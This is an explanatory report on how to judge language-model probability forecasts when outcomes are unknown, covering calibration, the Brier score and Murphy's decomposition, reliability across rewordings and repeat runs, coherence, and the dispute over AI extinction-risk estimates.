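# Reliability and calibration as tests of AI forecasts when the true answer is unknown

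## What do "calibration" and "reliability" mean for a forecast?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome the forecaster does not know. Weather services have long issued such forecasts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do too, and people ask them for the chance of an election result, a fall in a share price, a successful cyberattack or human extinction. The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait and count how often the events happen, but many of these questions take a long time to resolve, and some never do.

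*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), an early study of contradictions in model forecasts, contains two versions of one question about the Cavendish, a variety of banana. One is whether its share of global exports will "fall below 50%" by 2035. The other is whether its "contribution to worldwide banana exports" will "drop under 50%" before that year. Suppose a model returns 20% for the first and 35% for the second (invented numbers, for illustration). Nobody can yet check either number against the outcome, but one event cannot have two probabilities on the same information, so at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more, whatever the right figure is. A user who saw only one answer could not tell that rephrasing the question would have moved it by 15 points. Waiting until 2035 would not settle much either, because both outcomes are compatible with both numbers.

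Accuracy is how close a forecast is to the truth, and calibration is how well forecasts match outcomes over many questions. Measuring either requires knowing the outcomes. Reliability is whether a forecast stays the same when only the phrasing of the question changes, which anyone can check now.

### How a model yields a probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. This gives three main ways to get a forecast from it.

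The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a number. Prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) specify a reply in the form "Forecast: X%". The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing and training forecasting models, also includes a warning that overconfidence and reflexive hedging both lower the score. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disempowerment of humanity, and for a 90% interval around that probability. Researchers often call a number obtained this way a "verbalized" probability.

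Another way is to read the token probabilities directly. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For a yes/no question, one can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) took its confidence scores from probabilities of this kind. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the model writes a number, and the system computes the final forecast from that number, the other numbers the model might have written, and the token probability of each.

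The last way is to run the same question many times with some randomness (set by the "temperature") and count the answers. If 14 of 20 runs end in "yes", the forecast is 70%. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used a related method on political statements, drawing 30 responses per prompt and testing whether the majority answer was statistically significant. Kauk also ran each query five times, but each run already returned a probability, and averaging them only smoothed out differences between runs.

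Judging by their published prompts, forecasting studies mostly use the probability the model states in its answer. This is also the number users see. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that people and downstream automated systems usually get only the generated text. The choice of method matters because a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated probabilities are not, or the reverse.

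*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the numbers models state cluster at the ends of the scale, with stated confidence mostly between 80% and 100% and few mid-range values from reasoning models. Some of this clustering may come from what the prompt asks for. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks for an answer and then the chance that this answer is correct. On a yes/no question, 70% confidence in "no" is a 30% forecast for the event, and a sensible forecaster would never report confidence below 50%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses the model's confidence in its own probability, so a reply could combine a forecast of 30% with a confidence of 0.9 in that 30%. Here, "forecast" means only the probability of the event itself.

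### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given probability p. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single forecast of 20% on the banana question is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, and that would still be true in 2035.

Because forecasts rarely repeat exactly, analysts group them into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this error depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and that a forecaster can bring it close to zero by giving the overall average as the forecast for every question. For example,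 someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

A score that rewards more than calibration comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, began by observing that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears his name, in its usual form for yes/no events, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

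Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster gives p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Yuan and colleagues use a modified Brier score that compares a model's confidence with a figure derived from the forecasts of a human crowd, so a low value there shows agreement with the crowd rather than success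 in predicting outcomes.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

They are computed from forecasts grouped by the probability given. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts at probability pₖ, ōₖ the share of events in that group that happened, and ō the share of all events that happened.

- Calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − ōₖ)²
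- Discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²
- Base-rate uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Discrimination, which meteorologists call "resolution", measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. It has a minus sign because better discrimination lowers the score. Base-rate uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. It peaks at 0.25, when half the events happen.

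Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, half of which happen. Forecaster A gives every event 50%. Forecaster B gives 80% to 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 happen. Forecaster C sorts the events into the same two groups but gives them 90% and 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
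|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C: 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B is informative. C is overconfident by ten points in each group but still far more useful than A.

C's fault is also easy to repair. Anyone who has seen the results can replace each 90% with 80% and each 10% with 20%, which turns C into B. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of correction to derive Murphy's terms. Calibration error is how much the correction improves the forecaster's score (0.17 − 0.16), and discrimination is how much better the corrected forecast scores than the base rate alone (0.25 − 0.16). No such correction helps A. Zhu and Ebert write in teaching material for weather forecasters that statistical methods can always fix calibration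 in principle but cannot supply resolution. The correction does, however, require a set of known outcomes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's decomposition to proper scores in general.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applied the decomposition to language models. The models were given 3,000 settled yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. For Claude Opus, on events after the end of its training data, the calibration error was 0.012, the discrimination 0.034 and the base-rate uncertainty 0.215, which makes a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect recalibration would have improved that score by only 0.012. The model's main weakness was discrimination, which was about a sixth of the possible maximum. On older events, which its training data might have covered, both discrimination (0.048)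 and calibration error (0.023) were higher. Because the models had no search tool or news, the figures are weak evidence of the best that a current system can do, but they show that a model can be fairly well calibrated even when it has little information about the events.

### Three meanings of "reliability"

Murphy called the calibration term "reliability", and meteorologists still do. To them, a reliable forecaster is a calibrated one. Li and colleagues use the word the same way. Their "reliability" measures error, so a lower value is better, which is likely to confuse readers new to the term.

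Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, use "reliable" in a different sense, for a test that gives the same result when it measures the same thing again. They distinguish this from validity, which is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that shows three kilograms too many every morning is reliable in this sense, even though the weight it shows is wrong. Ceron and colleagues explicitly borrow the term from psychometrics. They count a model's stance on a political statement as reliable only if it stays consistent under repeated sampling, paraphrase, negation and a swap in the order of the answer options.

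In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. According to process reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on whether a reliable process produced it. Reliability in this sense requires a connection to truth, as it does in meteorology. Psychometrics has no such requirement, so a procedure that returned the same falsehood on every run would count as reliable there but not in epistemology.

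Papers on language models often mix these senses. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), for example, groups calibration and robustness to rewording together under "reliability". That grouping is awkward here because only calibration requires known outcomes to measure. From here on, "reliability" has only its psychometric meaning, the degree to which a forecasting procedure gives the same answer to the same question when things that should not matter vary. Repeatability is reliability when the identical prompt is run again, and wording stability is reliability when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning.

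### Why a steady forecast can still be wrong

Suppose a model answers 90% to each of the 100 questions above, on every run and in every wording. The model is perfectly reliable, but only half the events happen, so its calibration error is (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16. Its discrimination is zero, and its Brier score is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by Forecaster A, who answered 50% every time. Repeat runs would not reveal the miscalibration, because the model would give the same answers again.

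Kauk's extinction figure is a practical example of this gap. He calls his measurement reliable based on five runs of a single English prompt, and the models converged on a median of 10%. But he also argues in the same paper that these answers are not independent judgments and likely echo the training data, including published polls of experts. If so, the agreement reflects the models' shared training data and is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

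*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reports an experiment, with known right answers, in which models were consistent but poorly calibrated. Nine models were given samples from a probability distribution and asked ten times to choose a phrase for it, such as "likely" or "very unlikely". The models generally chose the same phrase for the same input, but the phrases did not track the size of the numbers well, especially when they had to describe how uncertain a prediction was. Raising the temperature improved calibration slightly but made the models considerably less consistent. The result applies to forecasting only by analogy, because the models were putting a known probability into words, and "calibration" in this experiment means getting phrases into the right order.

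Calibration does not imply reliability either, since a model's forecasts can be calibrated under each of two wordings and still differ between them on individual questions.

### Coherence

A set of related forecasts is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists conditions for coherence. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. If one event implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. The probabilities of two events must add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both happen. The list also includes paraphrase, which logically belongs there because forecasts of 20% and 35% for two wordings of the same question contradict each other. For convenience, this report treats paraphrase under reliability, since it changes the wording of one question, while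 the other conditions link different questions.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the general requirement that forecasts are coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. Checking this takes only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events. So coherence, like reliability, can be checked with a process test, which is any test of a forecaster that doesn't require knowing the outcome.

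Such a test would catch some versions of the model that answers 90% to everything. If that model is asked whether an event will happen and then whether it won't, its two answers add up to 180%. But a model that gives 90% to the event and 10% to its negation passes the test, and it is exactly as miscalibrated on the same 100 questions. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%.

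### Two kinds of unknown answer

The banana question is unresolved, but its answer will be known later, and a forecast made today will then be included with others in a calibration table. Anyone who needs to act on the forecast before 2035 will have to do so without knowing its score.

An unobservable quantity is a harder case. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which uses panels of language models to estimate risks, gives the example of the probability that an attacker with specified capabilities succeeds against a defended target. Suppose the estimate is 30%, and one such attack then succeeds. The success is consistent with a true rate of 30%, but also with 10% or 60%. A long run of attacks under identical conditions would reveal the rate, but no such run is available because defences and attackers change between attempts. The same problem applies to the probability that the sea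 rises by a given amount under a specified emissions scenario. Only one sea level will be observed, under whatever emissions actually occur, and it will not reveal how probable the rise was under the scenario.

Kauk's question doesn't fit neatly into either category. It looks merely unresolved because human extinction is an event. But the prompt sets no deadline, so there is no date on which the answer would become "no", and if humans did go extinct, nobody would be alive to compute the Brier score.

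## What can calibration show when the answer is unknown?

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecasting system built by FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7%. A single forecast has no calibration of its own, so anyone who wants to check this one must first choose a group of forecasts to which it belongs. The group could be all the system's forecasts, only those about health, only those that look more than ten years ahead, or only those close to 7%.

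Whether a system appears calibrated can depend on how its forecasts are grouped. Suppose it gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events, 50 in politics and 50 in health. If 15 of the political events and 5 of the health events happen, the total is 20 out of 100, and the system is perfectly calibrated overall. But the events happened 30% of the time in politics and 10% in health, so the forecasts were off by ten percentage points in both fields.

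This is the reference-class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Any single event belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency, and nothing about the event determines which one is right. Someone with a question about colds would probably start with the health forecasts, then keep only those about infectious disease, then only those with distant deadlines. Each step leaves a group that resembles the question more closely but contains fewer resolved cases.

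### How many resolved cases a rare event needs

Small probabilities make the shortage worse. Suppose a system gives 10% to each of a series of events that really happen 5% of the time. To find the error, an analyst counts the events that happen and checks whether the count is too low for 10% to be believable. With a normal approximation to the count, the number of resolved cases this takes is

n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

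Here p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of judging a calibrated forecaster to be miscalibrated to 5% (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real error. For a stated probability of 10% and a true rate of 5%, the numerator is 0.77. Dividing by 0.05 gives 15.4, and squaring that gives about 240 cases.

| Stated probability | True rate | Resolved cases needed | Events if the forecast is right | Events at the true rate |
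|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 29 | 15 | 7 |
| 10% | 5% | 240 | 24 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,600 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 26,000 | 26 | 13 |

In every row, the forecast is twice the true rate. When the probabilities are small, the analyst can distinguish this error from chance only with enough cases to expect about 25 events if the forecast were right. Collecting that many cases takes longer when the event is rarer.

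All the cases must have the same stated probability, so a benchmark of 2,600 questions with varied forecasts would not be enough to check the 1% forecasts. The formula also assumes that the events are independent, and ten questions that depend on the same interest-rate decision provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Sample size matters even for common events. Lorenz and Fritz tested model estimates of success rates on cybersecurity tasks. They could not detect miscalibration where each rate came from 40 tasks, but found errors of 2.1 to 4.5 points where it came from 1,507.

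### How well calibrated are current models?

Researchers usually measure calibration on questions whose answers are known and assume that the result also holds for questions whose answers are unknown. In the most recent measurement, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight models 287 yes/no questions as they stood on July 1, 2026, with search tools limited to material published before that date. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) covers the tournament's 104 matches and measures the calibration of each model's favourite among win, draw and loss. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* reports results on 1,614 questions from Polymarket and the forecasting platform Metaculus that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*,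 Nel (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, that resolved in October and November 2025.

| Study | Questions | Forecaster | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 287 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.058 |
| Wang and colleagues | 287 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.110 |
| *FIFA World Cup 2026* | 104 | ChatGPT | 0.111 |
| *FIFA World Cup 2026* | 104 | Claude | 0.116 |
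| *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* | 1,614 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 |
| *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* | 1,614 | Human crowd | 0.055 |
| Nel | 300 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 |

An error of 0.110 means forecasts were on average 11 points away from the observed frequency. (Li and colleagues' calibration error of 0.012 for Claude Opus is an average of squared gaps, so the figure to compare with these is its square root, about 0.11.) GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same accuracy, with Brier scores of 0.173 and 0.181 after conversion from the paper's scale, so a ranking by accuracy would not show the difference in their calibration.

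Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show some error on these tests. If it spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten bins, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.06 between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies. GPT-6 Astra's error of 0.058 is therefore about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on a test of this size, while Claude Opus 5.5's error is clearly larger. For the 104 World Cup football matches, the chance level is closer to 0.09, so the results are compatible with both good calibration and moderate overconfidence. With 1,614 questions, the chance level is below 0.03, so Claude Sonnet 4's error of 0.104 is much stronger evidence of miscalibration, though that model dates from 2025.

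The table omits the worst figure in Nel's paper, an error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, because it is probably an artefact. Each model had to give a yes/no answer and then the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the events happened, so answering "yes" nearly every time would have been right about 40% of the time, but GPT-5.2's answers were right 65% of the time. It most likely often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in that "no". Three other models had errors between 0.28 and 0.30 and may have made the same mistake on some questions.

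The best-known comparison with people comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. For the best system, made by the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data showed no clear difference, though one may exist. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. The ranking also measures accuracy, of which calibration is only one component.

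Some of that accuracy may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench's market questions come with the current market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the forecasters with a baseline that repeats it. Of the 527 forecasters on the site in August 2026, 442 scored worse than this baseline, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A good record on such questions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on questions that no market has priced. However, when Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, the leading models still matched the market on the 54 questions that had a price. Without search tools, all eight models did worse than the market.

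Model developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Does calibration carry over to new questions?

A user who applies one of these figures to the 2040 forecast assumes that the question resembles the test questions and has about the same time horizon. The user also assumes that the same model will answer it with the same prompt and tools, and that the model had no access to the test answers.

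*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* contains a direct check of the first assumption. The researchers took forecasts from two small open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, and fitted two standard corrections on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. One, Platt scaling, passes every forecast through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. The other, isotonic regression, replaces forecasts with observed frequencies while keeping them in the same order. Both improved calibration on later questions from the same platforms. They then applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi:

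| Expected calibration error | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 |

On Kalshi, every correction except the paper's own method increased the error. The errors must have followed a different pattern there, or the same correction would have helped on both sets of questions. A user who looked only at the size of Qwen3-32B's uncorrected error would miss this and think its calibration had transferred, because that error is about the same on both sets. The paper's own method, a small language model that reads the question as well as the forecast, reduced the error on Kalshi to about 0.06 for both models, so some transfer is possible, at least between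 three platforms that all ask about current events.

AI systems may forecast other kinds of question less well. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Results on ordinary questions also depend on the test. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench but does worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets. In the study by Wang and colleagues, average Brier scores ranged from about 0.14 on health questions to 0.26 on culture questions, where answering 50% every time would have scored better.

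Forecasting also gets harder as events get further away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as well at 300 days as regular forecasters could at 60. That finding is about discrimination, but calibration could suffer too if a forecaster is not less confident about more distant dates. The questions that Wang and colleagues posed for July 2026 had deadlines between 2 and 184 days away. The deadline for the question about colds is more than 25 times as far away as the latest of these, and no language model's 14-year forecasts have resolved yet.

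The model may also change. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, damage calibration even when accuracy improves. A new version can therefore be more accurate and still need a new calibration test.

The last assumption fails when a test uses past events and the answers leak. A model that has seen the outcome will be confident and right, so its confidence will look well founded. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this as a reason to distrust papers that claim AI systems have beaten superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. Leaks are hard to prevent. Wang and colleagues set their search engine to return only pages from before July 1, 2026, but an automated reviewer still rejected 16% of about 300,000 results for containing later information. An archive of pages saved before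 that date, which cannot leak, gave the models most of the benefit they got from the search engine, so leaks probably explain little of the results.

### Process reliabilism and the generality problem

Process reliabilism judges a belief by the process that produced it, so it implies that a belief can deserve trust before anyone knows whether it is true. Alvin Goldman proposed the view in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), where he contrasted processes such as perception and memory with wishful thinking and guesswork. On this view, someone could trust the 7% today if the system that produced it has the right kind of record.

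Goldman's test counts true and false beliefs, but a forecast of 7% is neither true nor false, so degrees of belief need another measure. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), Jeff Dunn argues that this measure should be calibration rather than closeness to the truth. Suppose a process gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin. Its forecasts are always halfway between right and wrong, but they match the frequency of heads exactly, and no one could improve on them without information about the individual tosses.

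Weng Hong Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) evaluates the forecaster's grounds instead of the process. On this account, a 30% degree of belief is justified if the objective probability of the event, given the grounds the forecaster relied on, is about 30%. Richard Pettigrew's *What Is Justified Credence?* (2021) objects that neither Tang's account nor Dunn's explains why a match with frequencies or objective probabilities is worth having. Pettigrew proposes that a degree of belief is justified if it has the best expected accuracy of all those the forecaster could have based on the same grounds. Under a proper score such as Brier's, that is the objective probability given those grounds, so Pettigrew approves the same degrees of belief as Tang, and he argues that Dunn's account does too. The three disagree mainly about why calibration matters. This disagreement still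 matters to a user in practice, since on Pettigrew's view calibration is valuable only as a part of accuracy.

All three need to specify what counts as the process, or the grounds, behind a forecast. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this difficulty, known as the generality problem, in a 1998 paper. Suppose someone looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside. The process could be described as seeing, seeing in good light, or identifying trees by the shape of their leaves. Each has a different success rate, so whether the belief is justified depends on the description used, and reliabilism does not specify which one to use.

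How well calibrated a language model is depends on whether the process being judged is the model alone, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with its prompt, sampling settings and search tools. On the questions posed by Wang and colleagues, Kimi K3 had a Brier score of about 0.24 without tools, barely better than answering 50% to every question, and 0.18 with search. Search lowered the calibration error of seven of the eight models but raised that of the least accurate, Qwen3.6-35B, from 0.125 to 0.139, even though its Brier score improved.

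The reference-class problem is easier for software in one respect. A developer can record the model version, prompt, settings and tools, then run the same combination on hundreds of other questions, whereas nobody can reproduce the state of mind in which a person made a forecast. Live web search makes the process somewhat less repeatable, because its results change over time. The sensible process to test is the one the user will run. Even a complete description of that process doesn't settle which questions to test it on, so the reference-class problem remains. Defining the process so narrowly that it includes the question itself would leave only one case, and a single outcome of 0 or 1 can never match a forecast of 7%.

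### The dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe

Both problems are most severe for the risk that AI destroys humanity. People already ask forecasting systems about this risk. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which he and Metaculus's director of product asked the company's AI forecaster whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Kauk's 241 models gave a median estimate of 10% for a similar catastrophe.

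In their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. The essay is about human forecasters, but its reasoning applies equally to models. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. For human extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is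 personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only with a track record.

Judgments differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
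| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The form of the question can matter more than who answers it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, discusses a survey that asked college graduates for the same risk as a percentage. The median answer was 2%. A follow-up first mentioned that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

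Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not settle who is right about small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. They calculate that it would take about a trillion events for the Brier score to show reliably that the forecaster with the 1% minimum is worse. With the logarithmic score, another proper score, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

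That goes too far, because their figures come from comparing overall scores, where noise from ordinary questions hides small errors at the bottom of the scale. An analyst who looked only at the 1% forecasts could detect those errors much more easily. In their example, events given 1% happen 0.5% of the time on average, so by the table above 2,600 of them would be enough. One event in a hundred falls in that range, so the analyst would need 260,000 events in total. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. This check can't be done for AI extinction because nobody can assemble a reference class of 300 comparable cases.

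A policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes expressing this kind of ignorance with two numbers instead of one. In its example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability of a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so at most four can have a star, which gives a "Plausibility" of 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, and it closes once all the sides are visible. For AI risk, the brief advises policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

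Giving two numbers is more honest, but a person who has to act must still turn them into a decision. Suppose a star would cost $60, and insurance against it costs $15. If the probability of a star is 1/6, the expected loss is $10 and the insurance is a bad deal. If it is 4/6, the expected loss is $40 and the insurance is a bargain. The break-even probability is 15/60, or 25%. Anyone who buys the insurance to save money acts as if the probability were above 25%, and anyone who declines acts as if it were below, even if they never mention a number.

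The main argument for giving even poor estimates is that every decision contains an implicit forecast, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues. A government that declines to restrict AI development because the risk is too uncertain is also acting on a forecast, and a stated probability at least gives critics something to examine. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Others defend rough numbers by arguing that people always know something. In titotal's summary of this argument, someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion. He answers that such limits keep a guess about a population within about five orders of magnitude, but a probability has no lower limit except zero,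 so a guess about extinction can be wrong by almost any factor.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give an answer that does not depend on accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a number without a method behind it is not such a reason. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and favour policies that would be useful across a wide range of risk estimates. The argument about implicit forecasts does not refute this. It shows only that a decision implies a probability above or below some threshold, and a rough range is sometimes enough to establish that.

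A precaution that would eliminate the extinction risk, at a thousandth of the cost of the catastrophe, is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%. The middle half of the AI experts in the tournament gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, all above that threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1%, which includes estimates on both sides of the threshold. Their decision therefore depends on getting a small probability right, and no calibration record on resolved questions can show whether they have.

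## Does a model give the same forecast when asked again?

A user can ask a model the same question again even when no calibration record can settle it. If the model puts the risk of extinction at 4% on one run and 16% on the next, the user knows not to rely on either number alone. The test is also cheap. Kauk made 3,330 calls to language models for about $35.

### Why the answers differ

Most of the variation comes from sampling. At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and a different early word can lead to a different argument. One run on a ceasefire question might start from how often ceasefires happen and another from last week's news, so they may end at different percentages. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also lists differences in search results and small differences in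 the computation itself as sources of variation.

Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, it may not give the same answer twice. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. This usually makes no difference to the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one comes first, and the text diverges from there. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identifies varying server load, and therefore varying batch sizes, as the primary cause. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a finding that such differences in computation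 shifted test results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

Engineers can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that makes the output reproducible, even at higher temperatures if the user fixes the random seed. The software runs about 34% slower on average.

A model can give the same output every time without strongly favouring one answer. Suppose a model would forecast 5% on half of its sampled runs and 15% on the other half. At temperature zero, the user might see 5% every time and never learn about the 15%. As Messing points out, temperature zero hides this variance without eliminating it. A repeat test is therefore much more informative with sampling switched on.

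### The intraclass correlation

The usual summary of repeatability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose several models each answer one question several times. The answers vary partly because the models differ from one another, and partly because each model's answers change from run to run. The ICC is the share of the variance that lies between the models:

ICC = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within))

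The ICC is 1 if each model repeats its own forecasts exactly, and 0 if the models do not really differ and all the variation is between runs.

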